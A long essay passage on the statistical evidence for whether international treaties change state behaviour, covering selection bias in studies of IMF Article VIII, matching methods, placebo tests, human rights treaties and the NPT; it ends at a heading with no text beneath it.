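Each equation starts with a baseline (θ or α). The letters *w* and *x* stand for measured characteristics such as growth, and γ and β for their weights. The error terms, μ and ε, cover everything unmeasured. Nobody can observe the propensities, *z* and *y*, directly. A country signs if its *z* is above zero, and it has restrictions if its *y* is above zero.

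The correction depends on how the error terms are correlated. A government with an unmeasured enthusiasm for open markets has a high μ, because it is keen to sign, and a low ε, because it is reluctant to restrict. If such governments are typical, μ and ε are negatively correlated. A single-equation model of behaviour leaves out this correlation, so its estimate of the effect of signing includes the effect of the correlation and overstates the treaty's power. If the correlation were positive, the model would understate the treaty's power, and if there were none, the model would need no correction.

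Unlikely signatories make it possible to estimate the correlation between two things that nobody has measured. Suppose two signatories have similar economies, but circumstances favoured signing in one and made it improbable in the other. The unlikely signatory probably had some unmeasured reason to sign, so its μ is high. If unlikely signatories go on to have fewer restrictions than predictable ones, the correlation is negative.

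The comparison works only if some circumstance affects whether a state signs but doesn't directly affect its restrictions. If it directly affected both, it might itself explain the difference in behaviour. Without such a circumstance, the estimate depends entirely on an assumption about how the error terms are distributed. Von Stein assumed a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve.

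Von Stein estimated a highly significant correlation of −0.533 for signatories and a statistically insignificant one of −0.339 for other countries. A correlation in one group is enough to bias the simpler model. She suggests that the IMF finds it easier to keep unready countries from signing than to get countries that are ready to sign. This would leave few signatories that are unwilling to comply, but some non-signatories that would comply if they joined.

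She then predicted the average non-signatory's behaviour using first the non-signatories' equation and then the signatories' equation. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing reduced the chance of new ones by 13 percentage points. From the second year the effect almost disappeared, although the uncorrected estimate for the second year was 23 points. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent effect to selection.

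Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states. In her account, the effort and political capital needed to qualify work like the entry cost in Martin's model, so signing could be a useful signal to investors even if it did not change how countries behaved. She thinks the IMF does a great deal to persuade countries to liberalise, both before and after they sign, but that the legal commitment adds little.

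### The reply

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection is a real problem but reject most of von Stein's conclusions. They argue that a treaty can constrain even the states it has screened, because a government that signs sincerely will sometimes meet difficulties it did not foresee, and concern for its reputation may then lead it to comply.

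Simmons and Hopkins also argue that anticipatory compliance should count as an effect of the treaty. A government that fears breaking its commitments has good reason to make sure it can comply before it signs. If many governments behaved this way, Simmons's original estimate was too low, because it left out the effect of Article VIII before they signed. This is plausible, but Simmons and Hopkins do not estimate how many governments lifted restrictions for this reason. If a government lifted its restrictions in 1990 and signed in 1994, the change was an effect of Article VIII only if the government would have kept the restrictions without the prospect of signing, which cannot be determined from the dates alone.

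Their most damaging criticism concerns a variable in von Stein's model of why countries sign. The variable equals one in every year after a country signs. She added it because signing is permanent and she did not want those later years to influence her estimates. But any country in a later year has signed by definition, so the variable predicts signing perfectly, and her method has no valid solution when a variable does that. Software may print numbers anyway. When Simmons and Hopkins checked her model, it gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. They call her estimator inconsistent, meaning that its results would not approach the right answer even with unlimited data.

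Unmeasured motives cannot affect signing when it is certain, so the 1,232 observations where signing is certain contribute nothing to the estimated correlation. Von Stein's model has 1,288 observations of signatories, which leaves only about 56 to determine the estimate of −0.533. Most of these probably come from the year of signing, when the IMF expected countries to have no restrictions. The correlation may therefore reflect the IMF's entry requirement more than any lasting difference in political will.

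Simmons and Hopkins also argue that selection does not explain the gap between the two sets of results, since von Stein had changed several other features of the model at the same time. They made these changes one at a time, and the table gives their estimates of how much signing reduces the chance of restrictions one year after a country's last restriction.

| Model | Reduction (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
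|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original method (logit) | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same with probit, a similar method that assumes normal errors | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's controls for time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's behaviour equations without the selection correction | 16.4 | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Von Stein's full model | 12.9 | −3.5 to 28.5 |

Removing the selection correction raises von Stein's estimate by only 3.5 points, from 12.9 to 16.4. For countries that had restrictions the year before, the estimate rises from 9.8 to 13.7. How the models treat time matters much more. Countries that have gone without restrictions for several years tend to stay that way, so both models control for the time since a country last had restrictions. Simmons fitted a smooth curve to that time, while von Stein used separate indicators for the most recent years.

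This comparison is good evidence that von Stein overstated how much her correction had changed the results, but it uses the estimator that Simmons and Hopkins had just rejected, so it does little to show that selection is small. It also weakens Simmons's original finding, because a single technical choice about time halves the effect. Simmons and Hopkins reply that even the smaller effect is substantial. By their lowest estimate for that year, a country has a 24 per cent chance of returning to restrictions if it has not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it has. The interval for von Stein's full model includes both zero and Simmons's original 27 points, so her results cannot rule out either.

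### Matching

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that have similar measured characteristics. If two countries have similar economies and similar records of restrictions, and only one signs, the other's behaviour shows roughly what the signatory would have done without signing. Matching does not require unmeasured causes to follow a particular distribution, but it does require that none of them affects both signing and behaviour among countries with the same measured characteristics.

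To make that assumption more believable, Simmons and Hopkins looked for visible signs of political will. A government that wants an open economy might also let capital move freely or join GATT or the WTO. They thought democracies might be more inclined to openness too. Countries that allowed free movement of capital were about five times as likely to sign in any given year, but GATT or WTO membership and democracy had no statistically significant effect.

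They then divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year, so the period covered four years of its behaviour before the signature and one year after. Another 1,634 periods were possible comparisons. Periods could overlap, so a country that never signed in 30 years of data could supply 25 of them.

They estimated a propensity score for each period, the probability that a country with those characteristics would sign. The score averaged 43 per cent for the countries that signed and 2 per cent for the others, so most of the 1,634 periods were too different from the signings to be useful. They paired each signing with a period that had a similar propensity score and the same average rate of restrictions over the first four years. Some data were missing, so they filled the gaps in five slightly different ways and repeated the matching for each version.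 They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signings.

The groups were very similar before signing. In the first version of the data, 66 per cent of each had restrictions in the fourth year. Simmons and Hopkins estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing (95 per cent interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1). The later estimate is close to Simmons's original result, as they point out, but its interval also includes von Stein's 13 points.

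In the matched countries, however, restrictions barely fell before signing, from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent in the first version of the data. Simmons and Hopkins take this as a sign that changes before signing were less important than von Stein had argued. But restrictions fell much more among all future signatories, so the matching seems to have left out many of the countries that reformed early, which are the ones in dispute. Requiring both groups to have the same record before signing also removes anticipatory compliance from the estimate, so the method cannot test Simmons and Hopkins's claim that such compliance makes the treaty's total effect larger.

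A change of mind shortly before signing is harder to deal with. Two-thirds of the matched signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, and the IMF generally did not let countries sign until they had removed their restrictions. A new finance minister who took office in the fifth year might lift the restrictions and sign within months, while the matched country, with the same record but no new minister, would do neither. The estimated effect of Article VIII would include the effect of the appointment. Article VIII would be responsible for some of that effect if the minister lifted the restrictions mainly to qualify.

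Simmons and Hopkins admit that matching cannot rule out unmeasured causes. They recommend that country specialists study the matched pairs and look for differences that are missing from the data. This is sensible advice, since a specialist might notice a change that would not appear in any economic variable, such as the appointment of a new minister.

### Unmeasured causes and the size of the effect

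Later researchers tried to keep the advantage of a selection model without assuming normal errors. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) first tested several methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect and had hidden one cause of both joining and behaviour. Matching missed the true effect by an average of 41 to 145 per cent, depending on the simulation. A conventional joint model of joining and behaviour missed it by 2 to 14 per cent, and their more flexible version by no more than 7 per cent. The simulations favoured the joint models because the data included a hidden cause and a variable that affected only joining. Researchers who study real treaties can seldom be sure they have such a variable.

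Using the IMF data, Braumoeller and colleagues found that signing reduced signatories' chance of having restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and would have reduced non-signatories' chance by 10.5 points. The effect on signatories stayed between about 5 and 10 points for a decade. They conclude that Simmons was right about constraint and von Stein was right about screening. Their evidence for screening is that non-signatories would have had to change their behaviour more to comply.

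The estimate for signatories hardly depends on the correction, since a model that ignores unmeasured causes gives 5.7 points. The evidence on selection is less secure. The model assumes that the share of a country's neighbours that have signed affects its restrictions only by making it more likely to sign. Simmons argues that governments liberalise because their regional competitors do, which, if right, would violate this assumption. The estimated association between the unmeasured causes of signing and of restricting averages −0.024, with an interval from −0.457 to 0.635, so it could easily be negative or positive. For signatories the estimate was positive, the opposite of von Stein's finding.

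These researchers all agree that selection exists, and the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries greatly exaggerates the effect of Article VIII. The evidence also favours some constraint, probably smaller than Simmons first estimated, but its size and duration remain uncertain. Estimates range from about 6 to 24 points, partly because some are averages over many years and others describe the year after signing. It is also unclear whether countries reformed in order to sign, and a better statistical correction would not settle this without evidence of why governments acted when they did.

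Another approach is to measure some of the missing causes directly, as *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) does with changes of government. Researchers have also applied matching to the NPT, where the main unmeasured cause is how much a government wants nuclear weapons.

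## Tests using changed preferences, revealed preferences and false outcomes

Changes of government are easy to date, whereas a government's belief in a treaty is hard to measure. Suppose a pro-market government accepts Article VIII and then loses office to a party that favours controls. The legal commitment stays in force without the preferences that led to it. If the new government still leaves payments unrestricted, the beliefs of the people who signed no longer explain that policy well.

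### A new government inherits the promise

Grieco and colleagues used this idea to test Article VIII. They treated a shift to the left or right in a country's executive as a change in national preferences, which earlier statistical models of compliance had left out. They matched signatories with non-signatories, using a search algorithm to make the two groups as similar as possible. Then they tested whether signing had a different effect in countries whose government had moved from right to left, a shift that would be expected to increase sympathy for controls.

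A government's move to the left weakened the effect of Article VIII, but the effect remained significant. If the article only screened states, a left-wing government that inherited the commitment should restrict payments as readily as a similar government without it. The result is therefore evidence of constraint, but it offers less reassurance to anyone relying on a treaty, because the commitment had less influence on the governments most likely to want to break it.

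Party labels are only a rough guide to what governments want, since many left-wing parties had accepted open markets by the 1990s. Elections don't happen at random either, because a payments crisis can bring down a government and also tempt its successor to ration foreign currency. Countries may also tend to sign when their main parties already agree about open payments. A left-wing government in a signatory would then be less keen on controls than one elsewhere, and some of the remaining effect would be due to screening.

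Governments may also choose treaties with their successors in mind. *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash* (McWarda and Park 2025) studies bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. It argues that right-wing parties in developing countries accept strict terms to lock in pro-business policies, while left-wing parties seldom sign and get easier terms when they do. If so, a new left-wing government that inherits a treaty from the right faces stricter obligations than one that inherits from the left. Comparing the two governments' behavior would then mix up the effect of commitment with the effect of the treaty's strictness.

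### American pressure on members of the International Criminal Court

Preferences can also stay the same while keeping a promise becomes harder. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, began work in 2002. The United States did not join. It set out to sign immunity agreements with every country, committing each government not to hand Americans over to the Court (Cotton and Odongo 2007).

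Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, asked why some governments signed agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court and others refused. The United States asked both members and non-members of the Court to sign, and it threatened to cut off military aid to members that refused. Most early members had joined before they received this request, so they did not know the full consequences of membership when they chose it. Their answers were also public, unlike most decisions about secret weapons programmes.

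American power and the threat to military aid explain some of the signatures. But many of the governments that refused emphasised the Court's moral value. Those with a strong rule of law at home also emphasised the importance of keeping their word. Kelley concludes that both considerations influenced governments.

Only a refusal based on respect for the rule of law is clearly an effect of having joined the Court. That respect gives a government a reason to keep a commitment even if it doesn't care much about the Court, and the reason applies only to governments that have made the commitment. A refusal on moral grounds may reflect the same preference that led the government to join, because a government that believes in the Court might refuse to undermine it whether or not it is a member.

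The evidence has other possible explanations. Countries with strong courts tend to be rich and less dependent on American aid, and the European Union was urging its members and candidates to refuse. Governments also have an incentive to give honourable reasons in public. It was also unclear whether signing broke the Court's rules, since the United States based its request on Article 98 of the Court's statute, and a government that signed could therefore claim to be complying.

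Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a legal commitment more cleanly because the researcher randomly chooses who hears about it. Simmons (2010) reports in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the field, that when the political scientist Michael Tomz told some respondents that a policy would violate international law, they were much more likely to oppose it. This supports the idea that breaking a treaty can reduce a government's support at home. But Simmons warns that survey opinions do not easily translate into electoral pressure, and a government that builds weapons in secret may not expect the public to find out.

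### Inferring preferences from other treaties

Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to infer governments' preferences from the treaties they had accepted and refused. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' preferences from their votes. If a legislator has voted for nearly every tax rise, political scientists can predict that they will probably vote for the next one, without asking about their beliefs.

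The method places each state on a scale and gives each treaty a dividing point on the same scale. States on one side of the point will probably join the treaty, and those on the other side probably won't. A computer finds the positions and dividing points that best reproduce the actual ratifications. A state's estimated chance of joining a treaty then depends on how far it is from that treaty's dividing point. Lupu compared members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance of joining.

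In a hypothetical example, 20 states can join a new treaty against torture. Ten "willing" states have ratified almost every earlier human rights treaty, and the method gives each a 90 per cent chance of joining this one. Ten "reluctant" states have ratified almost none, and each has a 10 per cent chance. As predicted, nine willing states and one reluctant state join. The treaty has no effect on torture. On a scale where 10 is the worst, all the willing states score 2 and all the reluctant states score 8, whether or not they joined.

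The ten members average 2.6 and the ten non-members 7.4, so a simple comparison would suggest that the treaty improved scores by 4.8 points. Lupu's approach compares the nine willing members with the one willing non-member, and the one reluctant member with the nine reluctant non-members. Willing states score 2 and reluctant states score 8 whether or not they joined, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If the treaty had instead reduced every member's score by one point, the comparisons would be 1 against 2 for willing states and 7 against 8 for reluctant ones, and the estimated effect would be a one-point reduction.

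Lupu applied the method to three United Nations treaties. One is the women's rights convention known as CEDAW, which commits its members to ending discrimination against women. The others are the Convention against Torture and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Hill (2010) had already studied the same treaties in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* by matching countries on measured characteristics, without estimating their preferences from other treaties.

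| Treaty | Hill's estimate for members | Lupu's estimate for members |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAW | Better respect for women's rights | Better respect for women's rights |
| Convention against Torture | Worse practices | No significant effect |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Worse practices | No significant effect |

Hill's negative results are more likely to arise because some repressive governments join for the good publicity, expecting no penalty if they carry on as before, than because promising not to torture people causes more torture. Selection would then make the treaties look harmful, whereas critics of the NPT think it makes that treaty look more effective than it is. The negative effects disappear in Lupu's study, which fits this explanation, although the two studies also differ in other ways. The result for CEDAW is more convincing because it appears with both methods.

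A weakness of Lupu's method is that ratification records show how willing a government is to ratify, which may differ from how willing it is to comply. A dictatorship and a democracy that both ratify every treaty get the same position on the scale. The method also cannot easily distinguish an unwilling government from a willing one whose legislature blocks ratification. The United States, for example, signed CEDAW in 1980, but the Senate has never approved it.

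The matching studies of Article VIII would remain flawed even with a perfect estimate of each state's chance of joining, because a new minister could explain both why only one of two similar states joined and why it behaved better. The studies may also underestimate the treaty's effect, since, as Simmons points out, countries that never ratify may still adopt its norms. Researchers have since applied matching to the NPT, which has far fewer non-members.

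### Changing standards for measuring abuse

All these results depend on the human rights scores being comparable over time. Researchers usually derive the scores from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and for decades the scores showed little improvement. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that the reports became stricter as monitors gained better access and counted more kinds of mistreatment as abuse, so a country could improve without getting a better score.

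Suppose a country has 400 cases of torture in one year and 200 cases two decades later. If monitors find a quarter of the cases in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the reported number rises from 100 to 150 while the true number halves. If the country joined the Convention against Torture in between, the convention would appear to have increased torture.

Fariss's model estimates each country's underlying respect for human rights from many sources. It lets the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year. It assumes a constant standard for records of mass killings and executions, which researchers can revise as new evidence emerges. The corrected scores show that human rights have improved since about 1980, and that membership of the Convention against Torture is associated with better practices instead of worse ones.

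Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, object that the improvement comes largely from the assumption about killings. Governments may have become less likely to commit massacres but still torture no fewer prisoners. Even if Fariss is right about the scores, selection could still explain a positive association between membership and good behaviour. His argument gives strong reason to distrust the finding that these treaties do harm, but much less reason to believe that they do good.

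*Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, an evidence summary on the British government's website, reports that large statistical studies have broadly found little or no effect on human rights, and sometimes deterioration, but that their methods are controversial. Case studies, which can follow how activists use a treaty in a particular country, tend to be more favourable. But they are less systematic, and researchers may be drawn to countries where activists were able to use the treaty.

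Changes in measurement could mislead researchers about the NPT in the same way. If inspections improve, the number of known breaches could rise even if no more members are cheating than before.

### Treaty effects that should not exist

A placebo test checks whether a method finds treaty effects on outcomes that the treaty could not have affected. If it does, its findings about outcomes the treaty was meant to affect are less trustworthy. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran such a test in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They reran the 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. The only change was an added variable for membership of the WTO or its predecessor, GATT.

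Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in 34 per cent of the models. Chance alone should produce such results in about 10 per cent at the threshold used. Twenty-five of the results also passed a threshold ten times as strict, so most were not borderline. Some were large enough to matter, with membership apparently reducing torture by 4.3 per cent and lengthening lives by about 2 per cent.

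Because trade could really make countries richer, healthier and perhaps gentler, Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the exercise with CITES, a 1975 convention that requires licences for trade in endangered animals and plants. CITES covers a minuscule share of world trade, and none of the 94 models was about the environment, yet it had a statistically significant effect in 27 per cent of them. Taken at face value, the estimates would mean that joining CITES cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent and the probability of political instability by 43 per cent.

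They then tried the standard remedies. Country fixed effects compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of permanent traits such as location. Year fixed effects remove changes that affect all countries in the same year. Country trends allow each country its own steady rate of change. The table shows the percentage of models in which membership had a significant effect.

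| Method | GATT/WTO | CITES |
|---|---|---|
| Models as published | 34 | 27 |
| Without any such remedy | 44 | 35 |
| Country fixed effects | 29 | 36 |
| Year fixed effects | 36 | 42 |
| Country and year fixed effects | 20 | 25 |
| Country trends | 17 | 26 |
| Country trends and country fixed effects | 20 | 31 |
| Matching | 31 | 22 |

No method got close to 10 per cent for both treaties. Matching removed 14 of the false effects of GATT and WTO membership but created 12 new ones. Closer matching did not help, because the false effects were about as common when the matched groups were very similar on measured characteristics.

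Correcting for one kind of hidden cause can make an estimate worse than correcting for none, which Chaudoin and colleagues call a "law of second best". This can happen when two errors partly cancel out. Suppose a permanent difference between countries inflates the estimated effect of a treaty by 5 points, while an unmeasured trend reduces it by 4. The estimate is then 1 point too high. Fixed effects would remove the error from the permanent difference but not the one from the trend, leaving the estimate 4 points too low.

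These results undermine the matching evidence on Article VIII, but not completely. Chaudoin and colleagues matched on the control variables in the original studies. Simmons and Hopkins also required signatories and non-signatories to have similar records of restrictions before signing, a more demanding comparison.

The figure of 34 per cent is the share of models that found an effect where there was probably none, not the share of published treaty effects that are false. The 94 models are not independent, since they come from only 16 studies, and nine of those studies produced no false effect of GATT or WTO membership. Chaudoin and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse in research on ratification, because a state's reasons for joining a treaty are so close to its reasons for complying. However, researchers who study ratification usually choose control variables with selection in mind,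 and most of the researchers behind these 16 studies had no reason to.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Since no remedy was reliable, Chaudoin and colleagues recommend asking how much hidden selection it would take to account for a result. Their sensitivity test, adapted from work by the economists Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber, compares that amount with the selection researchers can measure.

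One of the suspicious results was that joining GATT or the WTO raised government revenue by 3.684 percentage points of national income. The WTO limits tariffs, which are a source of revenue, so an increase is surprising. Countries that join also tend to be better governed, and better-governed countries are better at collecting taxes. The test takes three steps:

1. Calculate how different members and non-members would have to be in their hidden causes of revenue if membership had no effect. This is the estimated effect multiplied by the share of the variation in membership that measured characteristics leave unexplained: 3.684 × 0.634 = 2.336.
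2. Calculate how different they would be if hidden causes were as closely linked to membership as measured ones. Measured characteristics predict revenue 0.784 points higher for members. Divide this by the variance of the predicted part of revenue (7.262) and multiply by the variance of the unexplained part (30.20). The result is about 3.26.
3. Divide the first number by the second: 2.336 ÷ 3.26 = 0.72.

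Hidden selection would therefore need to be only 72 per cent as strong as measured selection to explain the whole effect. That seems quite possible, so the result is fragile. It would be more reassuring if hidden selection had to be much stronger than measured selection to explain the effect.

The result depends heavily on which measured characteristics serve as the benchmark for hidden selection. The ratio of 0.72 uses five characteristics that theory links to joining GATT or the WTO, including income, population and oil production. When Chaudoin and colleagues used every variable in the original study, the ratio rose to 1.41 and the same doubtful result looked robust. Many of those variables had nothing to do with joining, so including them made measured selection look weak and set the benchmark too low.

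Some findings pass the test. In a study by Todd Allee and Jamie Scalera, countries that had to make demanding reforms to enter GATT or the WTO had 65 per cent more trade afterwards. Hidden selection would have to be 1.89 times as strong as selection on population, income and type of government to explain this result. The finding also makes sense in theory, since deeper commitments should have larger effects.

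Even so, a high ratio is reassuring only if the measured characteristics include most of what matters. Income and population may be a good guide to why countries join a trade body. But for a treaty against nuclear weapons, the main cause of both joining and complying is probably how much a government wants a bomb. This could easily matter several times as much as anything in a standard dataset, in which case a ratio of 2 would prove little. Chaudoin and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a related test for matched data, which calculates how much more likely a hidden trait would have to make countries to join in order to explain away a result. If the answer is twice as likely, they find it plausible that a group of human rights signatories shares a commitment that strong.

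### Combining the studies

Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to combine all the quantitative research on treaties. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

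Combining studies reduces random error but not a bias that the studies share. If governments that already want open markets join trade agreements, 50 studies that neglect this will agree with one another and all be wrong. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, also lists GATT among the most successful treaties for social outcomes, with reductions in child labour and easier migration to new members. Trade could plausibly have such effects, but a placebo test should make one suspicious of results like these.

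Newer evidence supports the trade finding. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a 2025 working paper, compiles 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. The estimates vary widely in size and even in direction, but on average they show that membership increases trade. Trade is also easier to study than most subjects, because researchers can compare each country's trade with many partners and allow for the partners' size and distance. They have no comparable amount of data on decisions to build nuclear weapons.

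Of the treaties in Hoffman's review, the Convention on the Rights of the Child appears to have the most harmful effects, and the combined studies link it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for breaking them. This explanation is about which governments join, so it gives little reason to think the convention itself harmed children.

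Estimated effects were largest in studies that measured from the date of signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from the date a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But selection would produce the same pattern if governments sign when they are already changing course, as von Stein argued about Article VIII.

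The review's most influential claim is that, outside trade and finance, treaties with penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion had larger effects, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team had set out its plan to examine enforcement in the protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is unlikely to have noticed this pattern by accident after trying many others. The finding also agrees with Downs and colleagues' argument that deep agreements need enforcement.

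But, as with the correlation Downs found between depth and enforcement, the result may come from which states accept penalties, not from the penalties themselves. Classifying agreements by their written penalties also works badly for the NPT, because its enforcement is informal. Better evidence would come from cases where the penalty changed after a state joined, for reasons unrelated to that state's plans.

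## Cross-national statistics on the NPT and nuclear weapons programmes

Researchers have few nuclear weapons programmes to study. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* counts 16 states, besides the five recognised nuclear powers, that had an active weapons programme at some time between 1968 and 2010. Nine of them belonged to the NPT during at least part of their programmes. A dataset with one row per country per year can have several thousand rows, but nearly all describe states that were not trying to build a bomb.

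Danny Bressler's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, reviews 13 early quantitative studies of the treaty's effect. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

It would be a mistake to simply count the studies on each side, because they cover much the same history and many of them may share the same errors. With so few programmes to study, researchers could also easily miss a real effect. Selection could also explain the six negative associations.

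### Matching states by their treaty habits

Bressler takes this tally from Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), who tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*. Lupu had already used governments' ratification records to study human rights treaties. He and Fuhrmann applied the same idea to the NPT, with data from 1970 to 2000, in three steps:

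1. They used records for about 280 universal treaties, meaning treaties open to every state, to estimate each state's chance of ratifying the NPT in each year.
2. They matched years in which a state was a member with years in which a similar state was not. Both states in a pair had a similar estimated chance of ratifying.
3. They ran a regression on the matched data to estimate how membership affected the chance of seeking nuclear weapons, holding other measured characteristics constant.

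For a state with rivals and the means to build a bomb, one study estimated the annual chance of pursuing one at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. The estimated chance of having a nuclear weapons programme was 15.00 per cent outside and 1.42 per cent inside. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far.

A state outside the treaty has a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year, which compounds to about 50 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.9335^10). The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for a member.

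These ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year and does not depend on earlier events. That is unlikely, because the risk would rise if a rival tested a weapon. Hidden differences between states can also change these figures. If half of the outsiders had an annual risk of 13.3 per cent and the other half had none, the average would still be 6.65 per cent, but only about 38 per cent would pursue a bomb within ten years.

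The estimates also describe a state at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons. A country with no rivals and no nuclear industry has almost no chance of seeking a bomb whether or not it belongs to the NPT, so multiplying the 5.5-point difference by the number of members does not give the number of programmes the treaty has prevented.

### An unexpected result

Fuhrmann and Lupu found that states with a higher estimated chance of ratifying the NPT were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, after controlling for membership. The opposite would be expected if the treaty mainly attracted states that didn't want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu interpret the result as a sign of self-binding, in which some governments expected to be tempted to seek a bomb and joined partly to make it harder to give in. If they are right, a simple comparison of members with non-members would understate the treaty's effect.

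Alternatively, a high score might show that a state is capable rather than tempted. Negotiating and ratifying hundreds of treaties takes diplomats and lawyers, and countries with plenty of both also tend to have engineers and money. Very poor countries are short of all of these. Statistical controls for wealth and industry would remove some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

The main result also depends on what the scores measure, because matching corrects for selection only if states with similar scores also have a similar desire for nuclear weapons. A government may have strong views about the bomb that its record on copyright or civil aviation treaties doesn't reveal. India has joined many treaties but has always refused to join the NPT. If the scores mostly measure how active a state is in international law, Fuhrmann and Lupu may have matched states that join treaties equally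 often but differ greatly in how much they want nuclear weapons.

An alternative is to use only agreements about nuclear matters. Kaplow (2015) did this to measure states' preferences on nonproliferation, with a scaling method similar to Lupu's. He used the scores to study enforcement, and found that a state's pattern of nuclear treaty memberships affects how likely other countries are to take costly action if it seeks a bomb. These scores are more relevant than scores based on treaties in general, but they would cause a different problem in a study of the NPT's effect. Joining the NPT obliges a state to accept safeguards and may lead it into other nuclear agreements, so researchers who matched states on those later commitments could remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

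### Could hidden selection explain the result?

Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated how much hidden selection it would take to explain away their findings. If matching worked perfectly, the two states in each pair were equally likely to be the member. To account for the result, a hidden difference between them would have to multiply one state's odds of membership by 3.4 or 6.7, depending on the test.

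A multiplier of 3.4 would turn an even chance between two states into a 77 to 23 split, and a multiplier of 6.7 would make it 87 to 13. The hidden cause would also have to be a very strong predictor of which states sought weapons. CSIS regards this as a lot of hidden selection. Both multipliers exceed the doubling of odds that Chaudoin and colleagues thought plausible for human rights treaties.

Still, the desire for a bomb could have a larger effect than that. Suppose nine in ten uninterested governments join, but only half of the interested ones do. The odds of joining are then 9 to 1 for the uninterested governments and 1 to 1 for the others, which gives a multiplier of 9. Matching would reduce this multiplier if general treaty habits partly reveal the desire for a bomb, but nobody knows how much they reveal. The bounds make it unlikely that a minor omission produced the result, but they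 give much less reason to rule out the desire for a bomb, which is the main factor that critics of the NPT think researchers have failed to measure.

### Few programmes and uncertain dates

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on a few dates. Suppose a study covers 300 country-years outside the treaty, in which six programmes began, and 1,500 inside it, in which nine began. The annual rates are 2 per cent and 0.6 per cent, so states outside the treaty look more than three times as likely to start a programme. If historians then find that two of the six programmes began slightly later than thought, after the states had joined, the rates become 1.3 and 0.7 per cent, and more than half of the difference disappears.

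Libya is an example of the difficulty. Kaplow dates its programme from 1970 to 2003. Libya signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975, so by these dates it began the programme as a non-member and continued it for 28 years as a member. A study of when programmes begin would classify Libya's as a non-member's programme, while a study of every year in which a state had a programme would classify it mostly as a member's. Most of Kaplow's dates come from a list by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, which omitted Libya.

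Researchers also disagree about what counts as a programme. Kaplow counts nine members that had one, including Romania, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, whereas Bressler's earlier essay named only five that had secretly worked towards weapons. Kaplow obtained similar results from a rival list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, which is reassuring about his findings. But CSIS cites work by Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan to warn that small changes in coding can alter research conclusions in this field.

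The comparison group is also small, and it shrank over time. By 2000 the only states outside the NPT were Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan, and three of those four had nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence about how states behave outside the treaty must therefore come from earlier decades and a handful of countries, such as India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Each had its own reasons for staying out, and matching can't increase the number of such cases.

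Secrecy could bias the results in either direction. A member that builds a bomb is breaking a promise, so it has more to hide than a non-member, and undiscovered programmes may be more common among members. This would make the treaty look more effective than it is. But inspectors look much harder at members, which could make their programmes easier to find.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, point out that scholars who judge the NPT by the number of violators treat each detected violation as a failure. They argue that detecting violations is one of the main purposes of the NPT and the IAEA, since other countries can respond only to a breach they know about. In their view, the system worked when it exposed North Korea's violations in the 1990s, even though North Korea later left the treaty and built a bomb. Their point about counting is right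 even if one disputes that verdict, since better inspections can make a treaty's record look worse.

### Could statistics settle the question?

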